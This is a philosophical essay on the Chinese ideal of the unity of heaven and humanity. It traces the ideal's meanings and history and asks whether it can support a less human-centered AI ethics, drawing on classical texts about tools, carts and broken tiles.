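# The Unity of Heaven and Humanity in AI Ethics: Humans, Nature and Machines in One Order

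## What do "heaven", "unity" and "human-centered" mean?

In Chinese thought, the unity of heaven and humanity (*tian ren he yi*, 天人合一) is the ideal that people and heaven belong together and, at their best, form one whole. Some writers on artificial intelligence now extend this ideal to machines. They argue that AI should belong to one order with humans and nature, and that engineers should not build it simply to serve humans. Mainstream AI ethics starts with humans. Alignment, for instance, means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit intended values, usually human ones, and the movement for "beneficial AI" aims to make AI good for humanity.

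Battaglia (2026) points out in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* that environmental ethicists often criticize human-centered thinking because it hides other beings and the ways people depend on them, while the European approach to AI ethics, with its emphasis on trustworthy systems and fundamental rights, tends to reaffirm it. Writers who apply the Chinese ideal to AI in effect extend the environmental criticism to machines. Whether the criticism still holds there depends on what they mean by "heaven", "unity" and "human-centered", since each term has several senses and people often switch between them.

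Most of the ideas come from three traditions. Confucianism goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE) and centers on cultivating virtue in family and public life, above all humaneness, or care for others. From the Song dynasty (960–1279) onward, the thinkers whom Western scholars call neo-Confucians combined this ethics with a theory that all things in the universe consist of qi, a vital stuff, and share underlying principles.

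Daoism takes its name from the dao, the way that the world follows and a person should follow. Early Daoists held that people are a small part of a larger whole, as Cline explains in *Early Ecological Ethics* (2024). Later Daoists also sought union with heaven through the body, using physical discipline and alchemy, a practice that *Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi* (2026) treats as distinctive to Daoism.

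Chinese Buddhism grew out of Indian teachings about suffering and awakening that reached China around the first century CE. Its Huayan school taught that each thing contains all the others. P. J. Ivanhoe writes in *Senses and Values of Oneness* that temples illustrate this idea with a figure of the Buddha inside a ring of mirrors.

### Heaven

"Heaven" translates *tian* (天), and "humanity" translates *ren* (人), meaning people. The Confucian virtue of humaneness is a different word, also romanized as *ren*. Fan He (2022), in *How heaven and humanity are united as one*, finds three senses of *tian* in uses of the phrase "unity of heaven and humanity". Tang and Li (2024), in *Analysis of the relationship between heaven and man in Neo-Confucianism*, divide the word's meanings in much the same way.

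Tian can be a divine power. Early rulers invoked it to prove their right to rule, and the Duke of Zhou, a statesman of the eleventh century BCE, warned that a king without virtue would soon lose the throne. The phrase then means that people share something with a god. In a text traditionally credited to Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian of the second century BCE, heaven has the same qi of joy and anger as humans, and the same feeling heart.

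Tian can also mean a moral order that runs through the world but is not a god. The unity of heaven and humanity then means that people become one with that order by making themselves good. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, claimed that whoever knows their own nature knows heaven. Fan He attributes this view of tian to most philosophers since the Song dynasty, including Zhang Zai (1020–1077), who held that sincerity joins heaven and humans.

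Tian can also mean nature. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, wrote that the stars and seasons follow constant laws, and he saw no reason to fear an eclipse. In this sense, "the unity of heaven and humanity" means that humans, animals and plants share one environment and all suffer when it decays. The modern scholar Ji Xianlin used the phrase this way, though the environmental reading came late in its history.

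Tang and Li concede that the boundaries between these senses are vague and that even a single text may mix them. Confucius, for example, remarked that heaven does not speak, yet the four seasons run their course and creatures are born. Tang and Li read this as a statement about a supreme ruler, but a new reader could just as well read it as a statement about nature.

The meaning given to tian makes a practical difference for AI. Engineers who understand it as a moral order will find advice about their own character in the phrase, while those who understand it as nature will find questions about electricity, water and ores. Neither kind of guidance follows from the other, and quoting the phrase can't settle which one it supports.

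### Unity

The other half of the phrase, *he yi* (合一), means "joined as one". Fan He explains that in the oldest surviving Chinese script, the character for "joined" showed a lid on a bronze pot. The picture is helpful because a lid and a pot form one thing while remaining separate parts.

Ivanhoe lists five ways of being one, which differ in how closely things are joined, and Fan He uses the list to interpret "the unity of Heaven and humanity." Ivanhoe had people and the natural world in mind, but the list is easy to extend to machines.

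| Way of being one | Ivanhoe's example | Could it include a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clark Kent and Superman, who are the same person | No: a machine is not the same thing as heaven or a human |
| Blended whole | A world in which every part passes in and out of every other | Yes, along with everything else |
| Parts of one body | An arm and the rest of the person | Perhaps a pacemaker, hardly a chatbot |
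| Members of one ecosystem | Species whose loss alters the system but rarely destroys it | As part of the surroundings; as a member, doubtful |
| Members of one group | A team, club, institution or tradition | Yes, if filling a role is enough |

If unity means that everything blends into one whole, machines qualify too easily. A data center takes in power and gives off heat, so it is certainly part of the world, but a landmine is as much a part of the world as a meadow. Everything belongs to the whole in this sense, so we can't conclude anything from that about how to design or treat AI.

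The ecosystem and the group are harder cases. An ecologist would count a dam as part of the fishes' surroundings, not as a member of the living community, even though it changes the river for every fish. AI hardware seems more like the dam than the fish. A hospital team can give software a regular job and come to depend on it, but the members of Ivanhoe's groups also take one another's interests as their own, to varying degrees. A machine would belong in that fuller sense only if it could care about its colleagues' interests or had interests of its own for them to care about, and people disagree about both.

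Fan He argues that heaven and humans can never be identical, so the phrase must have the loosest sense on the list, namely that heaven and humans are one in some respect and different in others. This conclusion is a little hasty, because ruling out identity still leaves four senses. Some neo-Confucians also wanted a much stronger unity than shared membership. Cheng Hao, an eleventh-century thinker whom Tang and Li discuss, objected even to the word "joining", because it implies that heaven and humans were two things to begin with. Ivanhoe describes the neo-Confucian view as a kind of identity between self and world, and finds the metaphysics behind it implausible today.

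The neo-Confucians also disagreed among themselves. A review of Ivanhoe's later book *Oneness*, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of two contemporaries, Wang Yangming (1472–1529) and Zhan Ruoshui. Wang tended to think that the human mind already includes all the principles of the outside world, while Zhan insisted that the mind must bring itself into line with them. So Fan He's loose sense is probably too weak for some of the people who held the ideal. It still prompts a good question for anyone who uses the phrase: in what respect are heaven and humanity one?

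Things can be one without being equal. Wang wrote that a good person forms one body with a child about to fall into a well, with frightened animals, with uprooted grass, and even with broken tiles and stones. Tiles are manufactured, so this is an obvious passage for a writer on AI to cite. But Wang also noted that people use their hands and feet to protect their eyes without thinking their hands worthless. For Wang, the world has an order of importance, as the body does. Ivanhoe describes this enlarged self as having a core and a periphery. The good person's concern for a tile amounts to regret when it breaks. A writer who goes from "humans, nature and machines are one" to "humans are not supreme" therefore needs a further argument.

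### Human-centered

These writers oppose what is usually called anthropocentrism, from the Greek for "human" and "center". *Anthropocentrism as the scapegoat of the environmental crisis* (Droz, 2022) reviewed 351 books and articles in five main languages and found that authors who use the word as a reproach mostly leave it undefined. It also lists what critics believe anthropocentrism leaves out, including animals, plants, ecosystems, gods, women, machines and AI. A word this broad is not much use until it is divided into narrower questions. For AI, there are three: who counts morally, who decides, and from whose standpoint people judge things.

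Who counts depends on who has moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral standing if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* gives the example of a camper who shoots a bear on a whim. If only humans have moral standing, the camper may have wronged other people by depriving them of a source of beauty, but has not wronged the bear. Similarly, someone who smashes a neighbor's laptop wrongs the neighbor, and wrongs the laptop only if laptops have moral standing.

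Someone can treat a thing well without recognizing that it has moral standing. Immanuel Kant condemned cruelty to dogs because it might harden people toward other people, not because it wronged the dog. Some things can also have more moral standing than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) distinguishes strong anthropocentrism, in which only humans have value in themselves, from weak anthropocentrism, in which other things have some value in themselves but human interests nearly always take priority.

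Droz distinguishes the beings a decision affects from the beings who have a say in it. Human decisions already affect every ecosystem on earth, but people cannot argue about norms with a forest, so somebody has to speak for it. In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have standing in court, represented by groups such as the Sierra Club, an American conservation organization. The forest would then count, though humans would still speak for it. A chatbot, however, can produce arguments about norms, whether or not it understands them, and an institution can let it make decisions. People may therefore face the question of whether machines should have a say well before they have settled whether machines count.

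The last sense of "human-centered" concerns standpoint. People think with human senses and minds, whatever they are thinking about. Mylius (2018), in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, uses the term "perceptual" for the part of this that comes from the sense organs. Zanghellini (2025), in *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, adds reasoning, emotion and concepts, and considers all of it inescapable. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic of the fourth to third centuries BCE, illustrates such limits by saying that nobody can explain the sea to a frog at the bottom of a well, or ice to a summer insect. In another story, a marquis feeds a treasured bird wine and meat, and the bird dies. Lai, in *Environmental concern*, draws the lesson that a limited standpoint is unavoidable, and that problems arise when people assume theirs is the only legitimate one.

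Something similar happens when people judge AI. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe two mistakes about language models, the systems behind chatbots. People may overlook a side factor that made a model fail at a task it is competent to do. Or they may deny that a model's way of solving a problem is real competence because humans solve it differently. Correcting these mistakes makes judgments of a model more accurate, but it does not give the model moral standing.

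A person can be human-centered on one of the three questions and not on another. Zanghellini holds that animals have moral rights because their well-being matters independently of ours, but also that humans are the responsible agents, can judge only as humans, and may put human life first when a bear attacks. Conversely, a city council that cares only about its residents might let an AI system dispatch ambulances. It would then be human-centered about who counts while handing some decisions to a machine. So people who call for "less human-centered AI" could want more care for rivers, more authority for machines or more modesty about human judgment, and those who want more care for rivers may well dread giving machines more authority.

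### Wholes and parts

People who agree that nonhumans matter morally can still disagree about whether only individual creatures do. Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems and species also matter morally in themselves. Rabbits have badly damaged ecosystems in Australia, and many environmentalists see a duty to kill them, while a defender of individual animals will hesitate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of the last surviving panda. If only individual conscious animals matter, we owe the panda no more than we owe a pet cat, and many environmental philosophers think that is wrong.

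Holism is a broader idea that treats the whole, or the relations within it, as prior to the separate parts. It also applies outside ecology, as when a football coach drops the best striker because the team plays better without that player. The unity of heaven and humanity is holistic on most readings, but it is ecocentric only if tian means nature and nature matters for its own sake. Someone who accepts that humans depend on the living world, but protects it only for the sake of humans, has a holistic view of the facts and a human-centered view of what matters for its own sake.

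Authors often want both. In one passage, Xunzi told people to keep axes out of the forests while the trees were flowering and nets out of the marshes while the fish were breeding, so that the common people would have a surplus. Cline points to another passage, in which the goal is for the myriad things each to obtain what is appropriate for them, and concludes that Xunzi thought both aims worth pursuing and saw no need to choose between them.

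## How did an old phrase come to be about nature and then about AI?

The four-character phrase *tian ren he yi* is later than the classics that people quote to support it, and for most of its history it had little to do with the natural environment. Fan He finds it in no text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) or the Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE). *Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi* dates it to Confucian writings of the later Han but names no such text, so Fan He's account is safer.

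### From shared qi to sincerity

The nearest Han wording comes from the *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals*, traditionally credited to Dong Zhongshu. It contains two formulas for the unity of heaven and humanity. One bases the unity on their shared qi and feelings, and the other on names, since things agree with their names and names agree with heaven. Fan He concludes that people of the time had no common understanding of the unity.

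Dong also looked for the unity in numbers, matching the twelve months of the year to the twelve large bones he counted in the human body. In Hou, Ji and Zhang (1996), *国学系列讲座讲演稿*, a set of Peking University lectures, the philosopher Zhang Dainian dismissed this as a forced comparison of no value.

Like "heaven", "humanity" had no settled meaning. In *“天人合一”观之原点辨正*, a study of the phrase's original meaning, the ethicist Tang Daixing (2017) argues that the human in Dong's theory was the emperor, not people in general. Tang also cites the historian Liu Zehua, who held that the unity of heaven and king remained central to the ideal until modern times, though the ideal included more than that.

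Zhang Zai wrote the four characters in the eleventh century while attacking Buddhism. He complained that Buddhists regard human life as an illusion and turn away from the world. He argued that Confucians reach sincerity through clear understanding, and clear understanding through sincerity, and that in this way heaven and humanity are one. A student can become a sage and reach heaven without leaving human affairs. Zhang thus united heaven and humanity through sincerity, where Dong had relied on qi or names. On Tang Daixing's reading, Zhang's "humanity" meant sages and those who might become sages, his "heaven" meant heavenly virtue, and his purpose was to regain the influence that Confucianism had lost to Buddhism and Daoism.

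The same chapter of Zhang's book contains a passage, known as the Western Inscription, that suits environmentalists much better. Zhang wrote that heaven is his father and earth is his mother, that everyone is his brother or sister, and that all things are his companions. The passage does not contain the phrase "the unity of heaven and humanity", but modern authors regularly quote the two together, and much of the phrase's current association with warmth toward animals and plants comes from the Inscription.

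The phrase became more common under the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties, from 1271 to 1912. Fan He, drawing on a survey by the philosopher Liu Xiaogan, reports at least 330 mentions, or about one every two years. Some concern natural laws and others moral principles, and Liu found no philosopher of the period who built a system around the phrase. Modern scholarship on the subject started slowly in the late 1950s but had produced nearly 2,600 articles by 2017, according to Tang Daixing. Mentions and articles are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the phrase matters more to modern scholars than it did to most of the Confucians they study.

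### The modern revival

The revival began as a defense of Chinese tradition. After the May Fourth Movement of 1919, a wave of protest and cultural reform, many intellectuals blamed that tradition for holding the country back. Others looked for something in it that the rest of the world might need. Fan He names three scholars who settled on the unity of heaven and humanity: Jin Yuelin, Qian Mu and Ji Xianlin. All three considered the idea distinctively Chinese, but they interpreted it differently. Jin took it to mean that the difference between subject and object disappears and the individual becomes one with the universe. Qian took it to mean that human life and heaven's mandate belong together, and he thought Western culture had separated them. Ji gave it an environmental meaning and offered it as a remedy for the damage to nature.

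Ji was a scholar of languages, and he told his audience at Peking University that he was an outsider to the subject. In his lecture, included in the volume by Hou and colleagues, he said that people depend on nature for food, clothing and shelter and can get them in two ways. They can take them by force, for which he used the English word "conquer", or receive them as one friend receives a gift from another. The second way, he said, was the unity of heaven and humanity. His examples of taking by force were filling in part of Lake Dianchi, in southwestern China, to make fields, and felling forests in Xishuangbanna, in the same region. He blamed both for floods.

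Ji openly presented his reading as a modern one, calling his 1993 essay a "new interpretation". In the lecture, he left the soundness of his proposal to be judged in the twenty-first century. He also claimed, much more boldly, that only Chinese and Eastern culture could save the world.

In *The Ecological Turn in New Confucian Humanism*, Tu (2001) writes that Qian Mu in Taiwan, Tang Junyi in Hong Kong and Feng Youlan in Beijing each decided, late in life and independently, that the unity of Heaven and humanity was the most important thing Confucianism could offer the world. All three were New Confucians, twentieth-century thinkers who tried to renew Confucianism. Tu calls their conclusion an ecological turn. He himself sees the unity as an "anthropocosmic" view, in which humans are embedded in the cosmic order.

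The label fits Feng best. He had accepted the Marxist idea of struggle but gave it up for an ideal of harmony, including harmony between humans and nature. Tu takes this as an implicit criticism of Mao Zedong's belief that humans could conquer nature. It is less clear whether the label fits the other two. Tang Junyi wrote about discovering heaven's mandate in one's own heart and mind, which might or might not lead a person to care for forests. Qian wrote about the human heart and the Way of Heaven, though according to Tang Daixing he also praised the mutual adjustment of humans and nature as China's greatest contribution to humankind.

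Tu asks whether the three were conscious of the ecological implications of their views but never quite says that they were, so some of the ecological interpretation is probably Tu's own. Among earlier thinkers, Xiong Shili held that humans and mountains come from the same vital forces, and Liang Shuming urged restraint in the use of natural resources. Tu says neither could sustain a case for an ethic that was not centered on humans, because the pull of modernization was too strong.

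### A place on an official list

On June 2, 2023, China's leader Xi Jinping named ten important elements of traditional Chinese culture in a speech at a Beijing meeting on cultural heritage (Xi, 2023, *在文化传承发展座谈会上的讲话*). The seventh, which he called an ecological idea, paired the unity of heaven and humanity with an old saying about the ten thousand things growing side by side. He listed philosophical thought separately, with other phrases. The list therefore emphasizes nature over the other meanings of tian.

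Shi's *九州共贯、多元一体*, part of a numbered series in the press, later explained the third item, on political unity. In July 2026 the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published a long article on the ecological item, Qiao (2026), *天人合一、万物并育的生态理念*. Qiao Qingju helps run the department for social and ecological questions at the Central Party School, which trains officials.

Qiao traces the practice of the ideal back to the legendary Yellow Emperor, who sowed crops in season and used timber sparingly. Qiao first gives Zhang Zai a moral reading, in which "heaven" is the moral nature people are born with and "humanity" is the effort they make afterward to fulfill it. Qiao adds that Zhang also meant the unity of humans with nature, and quotes the line about companions. Qiao ends by asking readers to combine the old idea with Xi's ecological thought, including his slogan that clear waters and green mountains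 are as good as mountains of gold and silver.

This status helps scholars who invoke the ideal. Jin and Qian had to defend Chinese tradition against the charge that it was backward, while a scholar today can cite the head of the Party in its favor. The listing presumably also makes the subject easier to publish on, and it gives Chinese authors who speak abroad an idea that sounds both ancient and current.

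Being on a list of cultural elements does not make the ideal a law or a technical standard, or give it authority over anyone who builds AI. The Party has not made the ideal its guiding doctrine either. In a later speech, *加快建设文化强国* (2025), Xi said that Chinese culture should be rooted in Chinese civilization but keep Marxism as its fundamental guide.

The official reading also allows more human control than many people who apply the ideal to AI would like. Qiao admires Dujiangyan, a river-control system more than two thousand years old, because its builders worked with the river's tendencies, but also says such works aim to steer nature in directions that benefit human development. Neither Xi's list nor Qiao's article mentions AI. A scholar who concludes from the ideal that humans are not supreme over machines can therefore gain some prestige by citing the list, but will have to supply the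 argument.

### The step to AI

Ji had connected the ideal with technology as early as the 1990s. He expected scientific progress to worsen the damage to nature rather than repair it. Yet he was delighted to report that the director of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called, at a conference in Hong Kong, for research in science and technology to be guided by the unity of heaven and humanity. Ji did not explain how this would change the way research was done.

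From 2017, the China programme of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, applied the old vocabulary to AI. Bing Song, now the institute's president, has used it to argue for a less human-centered approach to the technology. In August 2021 the programme also began the *co-becoming* project, which concerns a wider idea, gongsheng, the Chinese word for living together or co-becoming. The institute describes a world of entities that are embedded in one another and help create one another, and it traces this view to Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and folk belief. The project's first three workshops covered the life sciences, the construction of the concept and planetary governance, and led to a book in January 2024.

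This vocabulary understandably appeals to people who think about machines. "Heaven and humanity" names two parties, so a machine has to count as part of one or the other, whereas "co-becoming" can include any number of parties and an "entity" need not be alive or natural. Still, the institute presents the project as a way to rethink the self, other people and the environment, so machines are an addition to it.

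For Zhang Zai, the unity described what a person could become. Ji's environmental reading also made it a protest against human mastery of nature, which writers could then extend to mastery of machines. But people who conquer nature damage something that existed before them and keeps them alive. Software did not exist before people, and it does not keep them alive, at least not yet, so someone who objects to mastering it needs to explain what the harm would be.

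### Did the ideal exist before the phrase?

The historical critics mostly write about nature, but their objections also matter for AI, because those who extend the phrase to AI usually rely on the claim that the Chinese had an ancient and distinctive view of nature.

Fan He considers it important that the phrase does not appear in texts written before the Qin dynasty united China in 221 BCE. Thinkers in that period, the great age of Chinese philosophy, shared some central terms. Confucians, Daoists and Mohists (who taught that people should care for everyone alike) all built their theories around the dao. Fan He reasons that if the unity of heaven and humanity had been equally important to them, one would expect to find it in their writings too.

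The historian Yu Yingshi replies that the unity is a way of thinking, not a theory with fixed contents, so it can be present without the phrase. He finds one form in the *Book of Documents*, an early collection of royal speeches and records, where heaven's intelligence accords with the people's. He finds another in Mencius's remark that those who know their own nature know heaven. Yu sees this way of thinking in almost every part of Chinese culture, from art to politics.

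Yu is surely right that people can have an idea before they have a name for it, and Fan He grants the point. But as Liu Xiaogan points out, no ancient Chinese thinker could avoid discussing heaven and earth, so with enough analysis almost every thought can be connected with the unity. An idea that broad can't tell us much about how to treat a river, and even less about how to treat a robot. The claim to uniqueness is also weaker because, as Fan He notes with credit to Yu, ancient Greek philosophers had comparable exercises for cultivating the self.

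The philosopher Ren Milin (2026), in *从宗教的“天人合一”到哲学的“天人合一”*, offers a narrower defense, accepting that the wording is Zhang Zai's but tracing the idea to an old legend in which a ruler cuts the link between earth and heaven. Ren takes this to be a religious form of unity, which early Confucians turned into a moral one, open to anyone who cultivates virtue. Early Daoists had their own version, in which heaven and humans are one because both stand under the dao.

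*Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi* uses the same legend to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In one version, gods and people at first lived apart, then mixed, with disastrous results. The ruler restored the separation by putting one officer in charge of heaven and another in charge of earth. On this reading, separation came first and was good, and unity is an ideal that later thinkers projected onto the past.

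I think most readers would agree that the details of the story support separation, since the ruler acts to keep the two sides from intruding on each other. But who is right hardly matters for the environmental use of the phrase, because Ren says plainly that "heaven" in this legend is a ruling god and not nature.

### Was it ever about nature?

Li Shen, another critic, criticizes Ji directly. Li says that the four characters never refer to the unity of humans and nature in the texts where they appear. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim, and the later passages about natural laws that Fan He mentions would be the place to look for one. But being subject to the same laws as nature is different from living in harmony with it, since a logging company is subject to those laws too. Tang Daixing's reading of Zhang Zai's own sentence supports Li.

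Fan He observes that Ji and Li are partly discussing different things, since Li means the phrase itself and Ji means a broad idea. Ji's best evidence is the Western Inscription, which he quoted in his lecture. In it Zhang, an eleventh-century Confucian, regards all things as companions, but the text does not show that this was what he meant by the unity of heaven and humanity, or that other Chinese thinkers agreed with him.

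According to Gudula Linck's review of Heiner Roetz's *Mensch und Natur im alten China* (1984), the German sinologist accepted that some early texts, including Dong's, tie human order to the order of the cosmos. But he objected to treating these texts as Chinese thought in general, and countered with two philosophers who held opposing views. Xunzi celebrated the harnessing of nature as a human achievement, while the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi lamented it as a violation.

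In his lecture, Zhang Dainian drew a similar contrast between the tradition of unity and a rival one, which held that heaven and humans are distinct. Xunzi belonged to the rival tradition, as did Liu Yuxi, a thinker of the Tang dynasty (618–907), who argued that heaven and humans each surpass the other in some things. Liu said that in nature the strong prevail over the weak, but people can judge right and wrong. Zhang Dainian thought that each tradition was partly right.

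Qiao tries to reconcile Xunzi with the unity of heaven and humanity by reading Xunzi's "distinction" between the two as a division of roles, not a separation. This is a reasonable reading of the word, but it doesn't resolve Xunzi's disagreement with Zhuangzi, because two people can both believe that humans belong to nature and still disagree about whether to dam a river.

Sterckx, a historian of early China, also objects that writers who look for an ancient Chinese environmentalism tend to pick out edifying stories from the philosophers and ignore the society around them. These writers mistake instructions to live in harmony with nature for evidence that people did so. Sterckx doubts that farmers and other commoners experienced their surroundings as the cosmic unity the philosophers described.

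### What happened to the forests

In *Chinese Attitudes to Nature*, the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan (1976) compared Chinese ideals about nature with what happened to the land. He wrote that forests and woodland may once have covered almost half of what is now China, but by the early twentieth century they covered less than 9 percent. Farmers cleared them for fields, builders worked mainly in timber, and households needed fuel. The Song dynasty, which produced both Zhang Zai and some of China's finest landscape paintings, also had a small industrial revolution that ran largely on charcoal. Tuan cites an estimate that minting the iron and copper coins of 1080, three years after Zhang's death, would have taken 22,000 medium-sized trees if charcoal were the only fuel.

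Gentler activities damaged forests too. Buddhists protected the trees around their temples, but Buddhism also brought cremation to China, which used up a good deal of timber along the southeastern coast. Scribes used ink made with soot from burnt pine, and as the Tang bureaucracy grew, the Taihang mountains in the north lost their trees.

Officials noticed the loss of trees. The *Rites of Zhou*, an ancient handbook of government, describes inspectors who let people cut trees only at certain times, and Mencius told a king that he would never run short of timber if his people cut it in season. Qiao cites both as evidence that the ideal guided the state. Tuan thinks that crises prompted this concern, and that people valued trees because they were becoming scarce. Both could be true, since a ruler may respect the forest and also worry about firewood. But the rules show only what officials wanted,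 and the warnings continued for centuries. In the sixteenth century, a scholar described how people in Shanxi, in northern China, stripped the mountains and farmed the bare slopes. As a result, heavy rain would rush down to the plains and break the embankments.

To test his American students' admiration for Eastern wisdom, Tuan asked them to imagine a Chinese official who had read Emerson, Thoreau and John Muir at home, toured New England and the national parks, and returned to China full of praise for the way Americans look after their land.

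Fan He infers from the decline of northern China's environment that the ideal did little for conservation in the past, and doubts that it can do much now. The claim about the past is plausible, although nobody knows how many trees would have survived without such ideas. Tuan blames population growth and the power of an organized state, which would have made any ethic hard to uphold. The doubt about the present is less well supported, because a modern state can use laws, satellites and courts to act on an ideal. Fan He's argument is also hard to reconcile with Li Shen's, because if the phrase never meant harmony with nature, the loss of the forests doesn't show that it failed.

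The record rules out the flattering account that the Chinese lived in harmony with nature because their philosophers taught them to. Ji said with regret that China had the idea but did not act on it, and he recalled the 1958 slogan that the land would yield as much as people were bold enough to demand.

### What a modern reading may claim

A modern author can still use the phrase to talk about nature. Traditions often grow this way, and Zhang Zai reworked older Confucian material to answer the Buddhists. *儒家“天人合一”自然伦理的现代转化* (2014), by Xu Chun, a philosopher at Peking University, is a good example of how to do it openly. Xu concedes that the Confucian study of heaven and humanity is not the same as a theory of humans and nature. But it includes the ideas that people are part of nature, depend on it and have a responsibility to protect it. Xu argues that these ideas can be developed into an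 environmental ethic for the present.

An author who does this can fairly claim Chinese sources for the view, but not that the phrase always had this meaning or that all Chinese thinkers held the view. The author will also need separate evidence to show that the view changes how people behave.

Extending the phrase to AI requires more argument than extending it to nature. Environmental authors can at least cite passages about trees, animals and companions. Anyone who adds machines also needs a premise about what machines are and how they resemble the things in those passages, and the age of the phrase doesn't support that premise.

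In his nineties, Qian Mu announced that he had made a major breakthrough, the unity of heaven and humanity. His wife and students objected that the idea was centuries old. According to Tu, Qian answered emphatically that his understanding of it was entirely original. This is a helpful precedent for people who apply the ideal to AI, since they could make the same claim with even better reason and defend their understanding as a new idea.

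## Do the classical texts leave a place for machines?

Early Chinese authors wrote a good deal about carts, nets, ploughs, bows, well-sweeps and roof tiles. These passages are the closest the classics come to an account of machines, so any attempt to bring AI under the unity of heaven and humanity has to start with them. The general word for such things is *qi* (器), or "vessel", which covers tools and weapons as well as pots. It is not the same word as the *qi* that means vital stuff. Some authors credited vessels to sages who had studied the sky, while another told of an old man who thought a labor-saving device would ruin whoever used it.

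### Carts, nets and bows

The *Kaogongji*, a manual of crafts from around the fifth century BCE, survives as part of the *Rites of Zhou*. Near the beginning, it says that a good vessel requires heaven's seasons, earth's qi, fine materials and a skilled artisan. If the materials are fine and the artisan is skilled but the vessel still turns out badly, then the season or the place was wrong (Chinese text, Chinese Text Project). For example, an orange tree turns into a different, sour kind north of the Huai River, and smiths elsewhere can't match the swords of Wu and Yue, two southern states.

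*In Search of Technological Thought in China*, a chapter by the philosopher Yuk Hui published by Urbanomic, treats this rule as the first theoretical statement about technology in China. The rule is also the best passage for anyone who wants to include machines, because it presents a vessel as the joint product of heaven, earth and human work rather than an intrusion on nature. But "good" here means well made, so a sword can satisfy all four conditions. The same manual prescribes more tin in the bronze for halberds than for axes, and still more for arrowheads meant to kill.

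The author also compares the carriage to the cosmos. Its square frame stands for the earth and its round canopy for heaven, the thirty spokes of a wheel for the sun and moon, and the canopy's twenty-eight ribs for the stars. Other passages give practical advice. If the wheels are too high, people can't climb in, and if they are too low, the horse feels as if it were always going uphill. An ox-cart with straight shafts may strangle the ox on a slope unless somebody holds the shafts down. With a properly curved pole, the horse can travel a thousand miles without giving out, and the driver's robe lasts the year. The author calls this quality of the pole harmony (*he*, 和). It consists entirely in how the carriage affects the horse and the driver, and the author doesn't consider what would be good for the carriage itself.

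The *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual, interprets sixty-four six-line figures called hexagrams. The second chapter of part two of the *Great Treatise*, a commentary attached to it, describes how civilization began. A legendary ruler observed the sky, the earth and the markings of birds and beasts, and devised the figures from what he saw. He and later sages then invented nets, ploughs, boats, ox-carts, houses, coffins and writing. They "probably" took the idea for each from a hexagram, according to James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, which appears in the Chinese Text Project's *Xi Ci II*.

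If writing follows a pattern of the cosmos, perhaps a language model does too, since it is a device for handling writing. But the list also includes bows and arrows, and the author says their benefit was to strike awe into the world. The author evidently saw no conflict between such weapons and the statement, just before the story of the inventions, that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life.

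In a later passage, a duke shoots a falcon off a high wall. In the text, Confucius explains that the falcon is a bird, the bow and arrow are vessels, and the one who shoots is a person. A good person keeps the vessel ready and waits for the right time. This division suits most machines well, but it suits an AI agent less well, because the agent does some of the aiming when it decides for itself which files to open and which commands to run.

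### Helping heaven and earth

Chapter 22 of the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, gives people a larger part in the cosmos. In the version that Tu quotes, the most sincere people can fully realize their own nature, and through it human nature, and through that the nature of things. They can then help heaven and earth transform and nourish everything, and so form a trinity with them. A modern engineer could reasonably hope to join in this work by designing, say, a better way to purify water.

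The passage gives less guidance on machines themselves. A machine could be one of the things that people nourish, or a means of nourishing other things, but not a fourth partner in the trinity. The order of the steps also matters, because people must become sincere before they can do much for things.

Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentary on this classic became the standard one, thought that even lifeless things, which would include vessels, have a nature to realize. His students recorded him saying that the bricks of a step have the principle of bricks and a bamboo chair has the principle of a bamboo chair, and that a boat can travel only on water and a cart only on land. So one presumably realizes the nature of a chair by making it well and sitting on it. On this view, the nature of a machine is closely connected to what people can do with it. This is hard to apply to general-purpose AI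 models, because the companies that build them don't know in advance what the models will be good for.

Xunzi used the same trinity to separate the roles of heaven, earth and people. In chapter 17, the "Discourse on Heaven", he wrote that heaven has its seasons, earth has its resources and people have their government. He thought people who neglect their own part and long for heaven's are confused. He urged them to raise and manage things instead of glorifying and contemplating heaven, and to take charge of what heaven ordains and use it instead of obeying heaven and singing its praises.

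This leaves room for machines as instruments. Xunzi probably counts against the modern use of the ideal, though, because he invites people to manage things and says nothing of fellowship with them. In the same chapter, he lists the human heart, which governs the senses, among the things that heaven produces, and he says that a sage does not compete with heaven for its job. His point was that people should not waste effort trying to work out how heaven operates. Someone who builds an artificial mind might also seem to be competing with heaven, but it would be a stretch to attribute that worry to Xunzi.

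### Broken tiles

In his "Inquiry on the Great Learning", Wang Yangming orders his examples, from the child at the well to the broken tiles, so that each answers an objection to the one before. He imagines an objector who says that we feel for the child only because it belongs to our own species, so he moves on to animals. The objector replies that animals have feelings as we do, so Wang turns to plants. Plants are still alive, so he ends with tiles and stones, which have nothing in common with us that could explain our regret at seeing them broken.

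Wang's example is more useful to a writer on AI than any passage about carts, because it doesn't depend on whether a thing is conscious or like us in some other way, as most arguments for the moral standing of AI do. But Wang was mainly making a claim about people. Tu reads the passage as saying that the ability to respond to everything in the world is a defining characteristic of humans.

Tiles also appear in a Buddhist debate eight centuries earlier. Zhanran (711–782), a master of the Tiantai school, argued in *The Diamond Scalpel* that insentient things have Buddha-nature, the nature that makes awakening possible. A famous scripture, the *Nirvana Sutra*, explicitly excludes walls, tiles and stones, but Zhanran replied that this was a provisional teaching for people who were not ready for the full one. He held that a single reality ultimately constitutes everything, and that not even a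 tile or a speck of dust can be separated from it.

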